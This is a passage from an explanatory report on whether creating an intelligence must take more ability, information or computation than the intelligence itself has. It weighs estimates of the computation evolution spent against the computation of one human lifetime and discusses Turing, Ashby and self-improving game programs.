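# Does creating an intelligence take more resources than the intelligence itself has?

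## The claim and the quantities it compares

People have repeatedly argued that making an intelligent system takes more resources than the system itself has. They usually conclude that human-level AI must be a long way off, because nature arrived at human intelligence only through an immense search over hundreds of millions of years, and human engineers have nothing comparable at their disposal. The argument also covers reverse engineering, which means finding out how an existing intelligence, such as the brain, works. "Resources" can mean the designer's intelligence, the information the designer holds, or the computation the designer can carry out, and the argument's merits depend on which is meant.

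In this report, the target is the intelligent system that someone wants to build or reverse-engineer. The design process is whatever produces the target, whether or not it involves a designer. It can be evolution, a group of engineers, another AI, or a training run, which is the automated procedure that sets the parameters of a neural network.

### The argument in premises

1. A design process needs more resources than its target has.
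2. Evolution, the design process behind the human brain, had them, because it tried out enormous numbers of organisms over a very long time.
3. Human designers do not yet have more resources than a human-level mind.
4. Human-level AI must therefore wait until they do.

The first premise sets the threshold at the target's own resources, but people who find the third premise obvious tend to have in mind the resources evolution used, which are far greater. A research group could command more resources than one human mind and still have far fewer than evolution used. To get from that shortfall to the conclusion, the argument needs a further premise, that no method requiring far fewer resources than evolution's search would work.

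An online essay, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, reaches a similar conclusion by denying the second premise. It conjectures that finding a highly intelligent program is an optimisation problem whose difficulty grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution lacked the resources too. The essay attributes evolution's success to luck and an observation selection effect: in a large enough universe, intelligence evolves by luck on a few planets, and observers can only find themselves on one of those. Humans could not count on the same luck and would have to reverse-engineer the brain. A reader objected that this reasoning seems to rule out programs for chess and object recognition, which already existed. The author replied that such programs are narrow, but granted that human-level intelligence might be feasible even if the general problem is exponential. That concession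 makes the conjecture much weaker as a forecast.

### Where the intuition comes from

The first premise comes more from common sense than from measurement. *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (2001), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes the old assumption that it takes "a big, fancy, smart thing to create a lesser thing". Blacksmiths make horseshoes and potters make pots, never the other way round, so, the reasoning goes, whatever made human beings must have been grander than they are. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett called this the "trickle-down" theory of creation, with an all-knowing God at the top and everything else below. Darwin replaced it with a "bubble-up" theory, in which simple things give rise to more capable ones.

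In both papers Dennett quotes a Victorian critic who protested that, on Darwin's theory, "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. The critic thought this was absurd, but Dennett thinks it is true and a fair summary of Darwin. Dennett cites the critic as R. B. MacKenzie, 1868, but the Wellcome Collection's catalogue lists the book, *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, under Robert Mackenzie Beverley and dates it 1867.

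He finds a parallel in the work of the mathematician Alan Turing. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people, many with degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do their arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. A process that makes something can also be competent without understanding what it does, as can the thing it makes.

Even so, design is, in Dennett's words, "always both valuable and costly", and it accumulates through slow, wasteful, mindless search. The process is feasible because nature can keep, copy and reuse whatever useful things a search finds. Some finds also speed up later searches. Dennett calls these "cranes" and counts sex, language and culture among them. His account therefore replaces the clever maker with a search that uses a lot of resources. A supporter of the first premise could accept all of this and restate the premise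 in terms of computation.

Another, more everyday example of his concerns whether a product can be better than what made it. People draw straight lines with a straightedge, which a toolmaker made using an earlier straightedge, and so on back to crude early tools. Modern straightedges are far more accurate than those early tools because each generation of toolmakers used imperfect instruments to make slightly better ones.

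The technology writer Kevin Kelly took up the same puzzle in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He accepted that lesser things produce greater ones, citing children who surpass their parents and four billion years of evolution, but he questioned whether a mind can deliberately invent a better mind. A frog could not, and a chimpanzee probably could not, so some threshold of ability seems necessary, and Kelly saw no proof that humans are above it. His evidence is long out of date, since the latest success he cited was the chess computer Deep Blue's victory in 1997. The frog example still shows that deliberate invention takes some minimum of ability, but it gives no reason to think that this minimum rises with the intelligence of the mind being invented.

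### Three versions of the claim

The ability version is the claim that the designer must be at least as intelligent as the target. Natural selection is a direct counterexample, since it has little or no intelligence. Parenthood looks like another, since Pauline Einstein needed no knowledge of physics or neuroscience to have a son who developed general relativity. *Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dismisses the idea that a builder must by definition be as smart as what it builds, calling it the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry.

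A defender can answer that parents do not design their children. They pass on an existing design, and the mother's body builds the child without her instruction. That is right, but it makes evolution the designer, and evolution has less intelligence than Einstein's mother had. The ability version fails whether the mother or evolution counts as the designer. A narrower claim could still hold for engineers who work from understanding instead of searching blindly.

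In the information version of the claim, the designer must hold at least as much information or complexity as the target. The most rigorous form of this version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the physicist Emerson Pugh gave related reasons to doubt that a brain could fully understand itself.

In the computation version of the claim, the design process must use more computation than the target does. Evolution is the leading evidence for this version rather than a counterexample, because natural selection made up for its lack of insight by trying so many organisms. Any argument that estimates when AI will arrive from the amount of computation evolution used has to rely on this version.

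People can easily switch between versions of the claim mid-argument. The blacksmith and the potter make the first premise more plausible, but they illustrate a difference in ability. Evolution satisfies the second premise only if the resource is computation. Someone who accepts the first premise because of the blacksmith and the second because of evolution has accepted one claim about ability and another about computation, and no conclusion follows from the two together.

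### Design cost, running cost and copying cost

We also need to distinguish at least three amounts of computation for a single intelligent system. Design computation is everything used to obtain the first working target, including failed attempts. Running computation is what the finished target uses to operate, whether per second, per task or over a lifetime. Copying computation is what it takes to make another target when one already exists or its plan is known.

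The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, with FLOP/s for the number of such operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives an example from image recognition. A network called ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture. Its training compute, the total FLOP used to set its parameters, was about 10^19, a billion times as much. After a billion pictures, running the network has used as much compute as training it did, and after ten billion, ten times as much. A claim that design takes more compute than running is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the amount of running.

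Training compute is also only part of the resources that go into the design, which include abandoned runs, earlier networks and the researchers' work, all harder to count. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in software, contains estimates of the resources needed to run an emulation, but none for first fitting the model to experimental data. Fitting may well take a lot of resources, but the report found no benchmarks from which to work out a general figure.

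Copying usually takes the fewest resources of the three. Copying a trained network means copying a file. Copying a human being takes a pregnancy and a long upbringing, but this is far less than the evolutionary search that produced the first human brain took. Neither requires understanding how the original works. Parenthood therefore does not refute the computation version of the claim, because the parents did not have to design a brain.

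### The accounting of a search

Suppose that a design process works by search: it generates candidates, tries each of them out and keeps the best. Then

design cost = number of trials × cost per trial + overhead,

where the overhead covers everything apart from the trials, such as generating candidates and comparing their results.

If at least one trial runs a full-size candidate, one that uses as much computation per second as the finished target, for a full lifetime, that trial alone uses as much computation as the target does in its lifetime. The whole search uses at least that much, and any further trial or overhead adds to the total. For searches of this kind, a weak computation version of the claim therefore holds almost by definition. The same reasoning would apply to a search for better thermostats, because it depends only on the total including a full-size, full-lifetime trial.

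The interesting quantity is the ratio of design cost to lifetime running cost. If the candidates in a search have on average a fraction *s* of the target's size and run for a fraction *f* of its lifetime, then

design cost ÷ lifetime cost = number of trials × *s* × *f* + overhead ÷ lifetime cost.

Testing a million full-size candidates for a full lifetime each gives a ratio of at least a million. If a search instead runs a thousand candidates, each a hundredth of the target's size, for a thousandth of the target's lifetime, the trials use 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 of the target's lifetime resources. If the overhead is small, the whole design process takes about one percent of those resources. Whether such small, brief trials provide enough information to find a mind is an empirical question.

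A design process might also avoid most of the search. Engineers can work out part of a design from theory or borrow it from something that already exists. Dennett's cranes have the same effect, since a later search that starts from an earlier result does not repeat the computation that produced it. So the computation version is substantive only if someone specifies how large the ratio must be and explains why every design process would have to search in a way that uses that much computation.

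### A human lifetime in FLOP

To compare such costs with real computers one needs a figure for the brain. A convenient assumption is that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match it. A billion seconds is a little under 32 years, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Running one human-level target for a lifetime, meaning roughly the first thirty years, takes 10^24 FLOP. That total also includes all the learning that separates a thirty-year-old's abilities from a newborn's.

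10^24 FLOP is not much by current standards. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, performs more than 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so it could do a brain's thirty years of computation in under eight days. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that the world's data centres had between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s available for machine learning in 2024. Together they could have done the same amount of computation in about 1.5 to 9 minutes.

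The designers' thinking supports the same conclusion, if it counts as computation. A thousand engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 7.2 × 10^10 seconds of thought. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly seventy times the computation in a thirty-year lifetime. On the weakest reading, the argument's third premise is therefore false, because human designers already use more computation than a single human-level mind. To keep the premise, its supporters have to hold that design must take more computation than a lifetime by some very large factor.

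There is also no general rule that a computation can't use more resources than designing it did. A programmer who spends an hour writing a loop has used about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP of thought, by the same estimate. If the loop then runs for a year on a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses around 9,000 times as much. The loop may do nothing intelligent, so it isn't a counterexample to a claim about minds, but it shows that the claim would have to rest on something particular to intelligence.

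Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10 percent. He also noted that neuroscience has no consensus on the matter. These figures are judgments about what would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create, not measurements of what the brain does. A computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

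More recent work has not narrowed the range. Sharma gives 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with a central value of 10^16, and attributes the spread to what people choose to count. The low end includes only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Adding the processing in a neuron's branches, and then the slower chemical and glial activity around it, raises the total by orders of magnitude. Emulation copies the brain's internal workings as well as its performance. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware requirements for this "radically uncertain" and repeats a range spanning fifteen orders of magnitude from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists that study's three figures for the levels of detail its workshop participants found most plausible, along with Eric Drexler's 2018 estimate of less than 10^15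 FLOP/s.

| Source | What the figure covers | FLOP/s | FLOP over 10^9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Matching the brain's performance on tasks | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Sharma | Neural events counted as operations | 10^15 to 10^17 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| AI Impacts, from Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation at three levels of detail | 10^18, 10^22, 10^25 | 10^27, 10^31, 10^34 |
| *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, from Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation, full range | 10^15 to 10^30 | 10^24 to 10^39 |

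Most of the very large numbers are for emulation. They matter less to someone who wants a machine that performs as well as a person, by whatever internal means, than to someone who wants to reproduce a particular brain.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the comparison. When the trials in a search are themselves brains, the same FLOP/s figure is used to calculate both the computation needed for the design and the computation needed to run it. If the trials account for most of the design computation, the figure largely cancels out of the ratio. It doesn't cancel when one side of the comparison is a computer, so El Capitan would need less than two hours to match the brain's thirty years at 10^13 FLOP/s, but about two years at 10^17.

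## How much evolution spent to produce the human brain

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, a thirty-year lifetime comes to about 10^24 FLOP. To compare evolution with that figure, we have to decide what counts as evolution's computation, and the usual choice is the activity of nervous systems. On this view, every animal that ever lived was a trial. The trial used as much computation as the animal's nervous system performed in its lifetime, and the result was the animal's offspring, if any.

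### Shulman and Bostrom's calculation

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of the human brain in a year. We call such a figure an evolution estimate.

Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, which dominate animal biomass on land. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has 10^5 neurons and a honeybee just under 10^6, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so Shulman and Bostrom's assumption of 10^5 per insect was generous. It gives a total of 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to account for birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which brings the total to 10^25. Humans hardly affect it. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, so human brains held less than a ten-millionth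 of the world's neurons.

The estimate also requires a figure for the computation needed to simulate each neuron, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1,200,000. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies that by roughly 1,000 to 10,000. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units need roughly 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple model.

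Finally, they assumed a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To fit that into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than nature did:

required speed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron.

The published estimate is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The values in the table are recalculated from the same inputs, and the last column is the speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

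| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, cheapest case | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments, costliest case | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

The upper end of the printed range is right, but the lower end should be 10^34, not 10^31. Using 10^22 neurons would give 10^31, and the error may have come from there, since 10^19 insects with a thousand neurons each would have roughly that many. But the paper specifies 10^25 neurons. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes the passage with the range unchanged.

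The last two columns measure different things, since FLOP/s is a speed and FLOP is an amount of computation. Spreading the simulation over ten years instead of one would cut the required speed to a tenth but leave the total unchanged. Only the total can go into a ratio of the computation used to design the brain to the computation a brain performs in its lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom themselves lose this distinction when they describe their range as the number of neural computations performed in our evolutionary past. Reading the printed speeds as totals would understate the calculation's estimate of evolution's computation by a factor of about thirty million.

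### Cotra's 10^41 FLOP

The best-known total comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, have a world population of somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is a little over one operation per synapse per second.

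Cotra assumed that the average ancestor of humans computed about as much as a nematode and lived in a population of 10^21. She reasoned that the animals with the smallest and the largest brains now contribute similar amounts of computation in total. All nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, and seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24. For most of the past there were far fewer people, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same, so she based her estimate on the tiny animals.

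Cotra called these numbers rough guesses and said she had spent less time on this estimate than on her others. She thought it could be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of the simplest early animals might take more computation than simulating their nerves. But an engineer could use smaller populations and a less noisy measure of success than survival, which would make the estimate too high. She didn't adjust the figure, partly because these errors might offset each other.

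Her total is close to the lowest one in the table, but that isn't independent confirmation. Both calculations get 10^25 FLOP/s for all the world's animals. Shulman and Bostrom's assumes 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, and hers assumes 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each. If each neuron needs 1,000 FLOP/s instead, the two totals differ by a factor of 3,000.

### The ratio to one lifetime

Dividing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by 10^24 gives 10^17, so by her count evolution used as much computation as a hundred quadrillion human lifetimes.

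The search formula gives the same answer and shows which factors produce it. Suppose each worm lives for 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Then 10^31 worms lived over the whole period. Each was 10^-11 of the target's size, measured in FLOP/s, and ran for a thousandth of the target's lifetime, so the product is 10^31 × 10^-11 × 10^-3 = 10^17. The number of trials more than offset their small size and short duration. The assumed lifespan doesn't affect the product, because longer lives would mean proportionally fewer worms. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth, and 10^31 is at the low end of that range.

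A human brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s with 10^11 neurons uses 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. Dividing the smallest total in the table by the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime would therefore count an insect's neuron at 1 FLOP/s and a human's at 10,000. Comparing neuron-seconds instead counts every neuron equally. A billion years of 10^25 neurons is 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds, and a human lifetime is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20, so the ratio is 3 × 10^21. This is probably too high, since a human neuron has many more synapses than an insect's and ought to count for more.

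Hannun (2021) gives a much smaller ratio in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, which argues that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution. Hannun compares nearly four billion years of evolution with the few years in which a child becomes intelligent, and gets a factor of about 10^9. This ratio compares only durations, so it leaves out the enormous number of trials evolution ran in parallel. Hannun also mentions the objection that learning is "smart" and evolution "dumb", so the two can't be compared operation for operation. The objection is valid for what the computation achieved, but the computation version of the claim is about how much computation was done.

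### Counting every cell

Nervous systems are a late arrival, and some estimates include all of life. Yampolskiy quotes one by M. Mahoney, from a 2015 answer on the website Quora. Mahoney assumed 10^31 cells, mostly bacteria, with 10^6 DNA base pairs each, and a replication every 10^6 seconds. Three billion years is about 10^17 seconds, enough for 10^11 rounds of copying:

10^31 cells × 10^6 base pairs × 10^11 rounds = 10^48 copy operations.

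Including the steps by which cells read DNA into RNA and build proteins, Mahoney put the total closer to 10^50.

The Quora answer is a weak source, but its inputs hold up fairly well. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) estimated about 5 × 10^30 cells and 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, both within a factor of about five of Mahoney's numbers. The copying speed is less well supported. Mahoney's figures imply 10^31 operations per second, but *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) gives 2.5 × 10^29 nucleotide operations per second for the whole biosphere, about one-fortieth as many. The allowance for RNA and proteins is the weakest part. Landenmark and colleagues calculated that cells would perform about 10^39 operations per second if they were transcribing all the world's DNA into RNA at once, which would total 10^56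 operations over 10^17 seconds. They noted that the share being transcribed in nature is unknown and probably small.

*Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) reaches a similar total from energy. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts. Dividing that by the energy of a chemical bond gives 10^33 to 10^35 bonds made or broken per second, or 10^50 to 10^52 over about four billion years. The result depends heavily on what counts as an operation. The paper compares its total with two bounds that Philip Kurian published in 2025. The lower bound, which counts photons in the fibres of cells, is about ten orders of magnitude below the paper's figure. The upper bound, which assumes that all the mass-energy of living matter goes into computing, is eight to ten orders of magnitude above it.

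None of these operations is a FLOP, so dividing Mahoney's 10^50 by the 10^24 FLOP of a lifetime gives 10^26, a ratio that means little. Copying a DNA base and multiplying two numbers are different amounts of work. Lloyd and Reilly's unit allows a fairer comparison because they also applied it to the brain. They counted each release or binding of a neurotransmitter molecule at a synapse as one operation and estimated 10^19 operations per second, or 10^28 in a billion seconds.

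| Estimate | Evolution | One lifetime | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^41 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^17 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count | 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds | 10^20 neuron-seconds | 3 × 10^21 |
| Lloyd and Reilly | 10^50 to 10^52 molecular operations | 10^28 molecular operations | 10^22 to 10^24 |

On all three counts, evolution exceeded the threshold in the computation version by at least seventeen orders of magnitude. It would still exceed the threshold if the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s were off by a few orders of magnitude.

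### Which of this computation counts

Much of the total evolution had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think molecular evolution may account for a large part of all the selection that ever took place, but an engineer can run a computer on mains electricity without reinventing the chemistry by which cells obtain energy. This is an argument for counting only the evolution of nervous systems. However, Baum argued that some earlier developments matter too, because the genome's organisation makes it a good medium for an evolutionary search.

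Most of the nervous systems also belonged to animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a small worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, was also an ancestor of nematodes and insects. Since then, nematodes and insects have affected the human line as food, parasites and competitors, but their nervous systems weren't trials of anything that became a human brain. If the species on the human line never had more than 10^18 neurons in total at any one time, roughly the figure for people before agriculture, then over a billion years the ratio to one lifetime would be 3 × 10^14. The real number is unknown, since the early ancestors had small brains but may have been extremely numerous.

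Even within the human line, evolution wasn't directed toward intelligence. A cleverer animal may use more energy or mature later, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefit. Where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to be useful. Selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects, and can get stuck on a design that every small change makes worse, even when a much better one exists. They think an engineer running an evolutionary search on a computer could avoid much of this fairly easily.

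In evolution, each trial is an animal's life. An engineer could instead give a candidate a reasoning problem and discard it if it did badly, which might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a natural lifespan. Programs that prove theorems or play in simple game tournaments already develop in abstract settings like these.

One objection to this last saving is that the physical world supplied evolution with weather, predators and the consequences of every action, and neither Cotra's total nor Shulman and Bostrom's includes any computation for simulating them. Someone who thinks that general intelligence can only develop in a realistic environment has to add that computation, and simulating the world down to the smallest physical detail would take an infeasible amount. Robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would learn no faster than real time, and important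 steps might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom answer that nature is unlikely to be the best training ground for intelligence, and that an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better. That seems plausible, though in 2012 they had no experiment to test it.

They admit that they don't know how much all these savings would come to, and that for all anyone can tell it "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Starting from Cotra's ratio of 10^17, a saving of five orders leaves a search that needs a trillion lifetimes of computation, and a saving of ten leaves one that needs ten million. With a saving of 25, the whole search needs a hundred-millionth of one lifetime, and the computation version would be false for an engineer who made those savings. The higher ratio of 3 × 10^21 would also fall below one. So the calculation shows how much computation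 evolution used, but it doesn't settle whether an improved search would need more than a single lifetime's worth.

### How much information selection put into the genome

The figures are much smaller if the claim is about information. DNA has four bases, so each position in a genome can carry at most two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, so it can carry at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

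Most of that capacity may do nothing useful. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start from a figure of 700 megabytes and note that at least 7 percent of the sequence is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually reduce an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. At two bits per position, 7 percent is 49 megabytes, the text of about 80 books. Two bits is generous, because *Information Theory of Genomes* finds an average closer to one bit per position in highly functional regions of human DNA.

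Peck and Waxman cite the 49 megabytes to criticise the method behind the figure. Their counterexample uses the NK model, a standard model of evolution, in the extreme case where the effect of every position depends on all the others. A population starts from a random genome and accumulates beneficial mutations until no single change helps. With five million positions, this happens after about 17 mutations. Any single change would then do harm, so every position is under purifying selection. Counting those positions gives ten million bits from selection, even though nearly the whole sequence is as random as it was at the start. The parts of real genomes also interact, though less extremely, so counting protected positions can greatly overstate what selection contributed.

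Theorists have also calculated how fast selection can add information. In the simplest case, the less fit half of a population dies in each generation. Whether an individual survives is one bit of information, so an asexual lineage gains at most about one bit per generation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) traces the general relation behind this limit to J. B. S. Haldane and Motoo Kimura. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant to a whole population doesn't depend on how strong the selection is, and Kimura pointed out that this number equals the information gained. If the variant starts in one of every 1,024 individuals, its spread yields ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times gives one.

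The relation fails when organisms exchange genes. Sex can bring together good variants that arose in different individuals, so the same number of deaths can add more information to the genome. The physicist David MacKay calculated limits for a model in which each position contributes separately to fitness. The limit is on the order of one bit per generation without sex, and on the order of the square root of the genome's size with it. For 3.1 billion positions that would be roughly 56,000 bits per generation, if every position mattered. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that covers any form of selection, mutation and recombination. The information in a population can't grow faster than the population's size multiplied by the cost of selection, which they measure by how much fitness falls short of its maximum or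 varies between individuals.

Even the slowest of these rates would have been enough. Yampolskiy repeats an estimate of about 10^12 generations since life began, and 49 megabytes is only 4 × 10^8 bits. Selection also had to keep restoring information that mutation destroyed, and these limits on growth don't include that work. If Cotra's total is right, though, animals performed more than 10^31 FLOP for every bit the human genome can hold.

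The information came from the environment. Cacti are built for drought because plants that stored too little water died, so a cactus's form now indicates that the local climate is dry. Peck and Waxman explain the idea this way and point out that it works in both directions, because a dry climate also makes cacti more likely. The rule of natural selection contains almost none of this information, since it is the same for cacti and camels and takes a few sentences to state.

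Whether evolution satisfies the information version therefore depends on what counts as part of the design process. If the process is only the rule of variation and selection, it had far less information than the human genome, and the information version is false. If the process also includes the environment, it had plenty of information, and any law that conserves information would have to apply to the rule and the environment together. The information version can then stand, but it is no obstacle to human engineers, because they can collect information from the environment too.

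The genome also holds much less information than an adult brain. Cotra uses a figure of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which is at least 16,000 for every bit the genome can hold, so DNA can't specify them one by one. Evolution had to find instructions, less than a gigabyte in size, for growing a brain that learns. Development and experience supply the details.

### Whether the cost was necessary

Natural selection is a counterexample to the ability version despite these totals. Even if 10^41 FLOP of nervous activity counts as a kind of intelligence, it doesn't make natural selection a capable designer, because the activity took place in the animals it was selecting among. Worms and fish used it to find food and avoid being eaten, and none of them tried to design a better brain.

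When the resource is computation, evolution shows that one kind of search produced human intelligence using a certain amount of it. That kind of search may usually need more, because an observation selection effect would keep us from seeing any planets where the same amount of computation failed to produce intelligence. The amount evolution used is also very weak evidence of the minimum another method would need.

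Evolution's record suggests that the resources needed to find a design depend on the search method as well as the design. The number of possible sequences of 3.1 billion bases has almost 1.9 billion digits, so 10^40 creatures could have tried only a negligible fraction of them. Baum made this argument from his estimate of how many creatures have lived, and concluded that evolution can't have worked by brute force. It succeeded because useful genomes lie close enough to other useful genomes for small steps to lead from one to the next. A method that made better use of that structure, or started with more information about it, would need fewer trials.

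An example in Yampolskiy's paper shows how large the difference can be for even a trivial program. In 2017 Becker and Gottschlich used an evolutionary algorithm to write programs that print a given text. One that printed "hi" took 5,700 generations, and one that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200. Yampolskiy concluded from cases like this that evolving serious software from scratch takes more computation than anyone has, which may well be true of blind mutation and selection. But anyone who has learned a programming language can write one line that does the same job as either program, so the six million generations were due to the method used to find it.

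## Game programs that beat the people who wrote them

Programmers can't make a program play checkers better than they do just by writing down the right moves, because they don't know what those moves are. Game programs therefore test whether the ability version holds for engineers who understand what they are building. A match between the engineers and their program shows which plays better.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

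In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned but never completed, had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of every computer, a program seems unable to do anything its programmer couldn't.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could learn, but that with enough storage and speed the Analytical Engine could have imitated any digital machine, including one that learns. He also said that machines often surprised him. He argued that people who think this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A person can know every rule of chess without knowing the best opening move, and can likewise know how to tell a machine to do a computation without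 knowing the result.

Someone still has to write the program. Turing guessed that a program which could often pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation would need about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he thought sixty people might finish in fifty years. If they worked every day and discarded nothing, they would write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 × 10^9.

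He preferred to write a program that resembled a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as raising a human child. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates that work at less than one percent of the effort of programming the adult mind directly. The estimate is right for one successful child machine, since twenty years of one adult's time is 0.7 percent of 3,000 worker-years.

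But Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does. 150 attempts at twenty worker-years each would take as much work as writing the adult program, even without counting the work of programming the child machines. Turing hoped to need far fewer trials than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

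### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby answered the objection more directly in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which is reprinted in the collection *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He imagined a critic who argues that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knows that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in, and concludes that no machine can amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because the burning coal supplies the rest of the energy.

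Ashby thought the hard part of solving a problem was selecting the right answer. Possible answers are easy to generate, since a child who doodled for long enough would write down any equation. A designer can give a machine a test for the right answer and a source of variety, such as random numbers, and let it try possibilities until one passes. Ashby's Homeostat, a device of four interacting boxes, did this by trying settings from a table of about 300,000 random combinations until its four needles stayed steady at their central positions. Ashby didn't know beforehand which settings would work.

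He measured selection in bits. In one of his examples, a man chooses which of two plumbers to telephone, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

Suppose a combination lock has six dials with ten digits each, and an engineer builds a machine to open it. The engineer chooses "the bolt has moved" from eight possible signs of success, which is a three-bit selection. The machine then selects one of a million combinations, which is a selection of about 20 bits. The engineer has directed this much larger selection with only three bits, without needing to know the combination.

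The number of trials depends on what the machine can learn from each one. If the bolt moves only when all six digits are right, the machine may need a million trials. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, it needs at most sixty. If each trial shows which half of the remaining possibilities contains the combination, twenty are enough. Ashby made the same comparison for a problem with 1,000 components and 100 possible values for each. Searching every combination takes 10^2000 trials, but finding each component's value separately takes only 100,000, or a little over a day at one per second.

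So the machine can become better at selection than its designer, but it has to carry out the trials to do so. This refutes the ability version of the claim but not the computation version.

### Checkers programs

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. It looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted features of the board, such as each side's number of pieces. Samuel chose the possible features, but the program found the weights. As it played against another version of itself, it compared the score of a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. In 1959 Samuel reported that a program could learn in eight to ten hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it.

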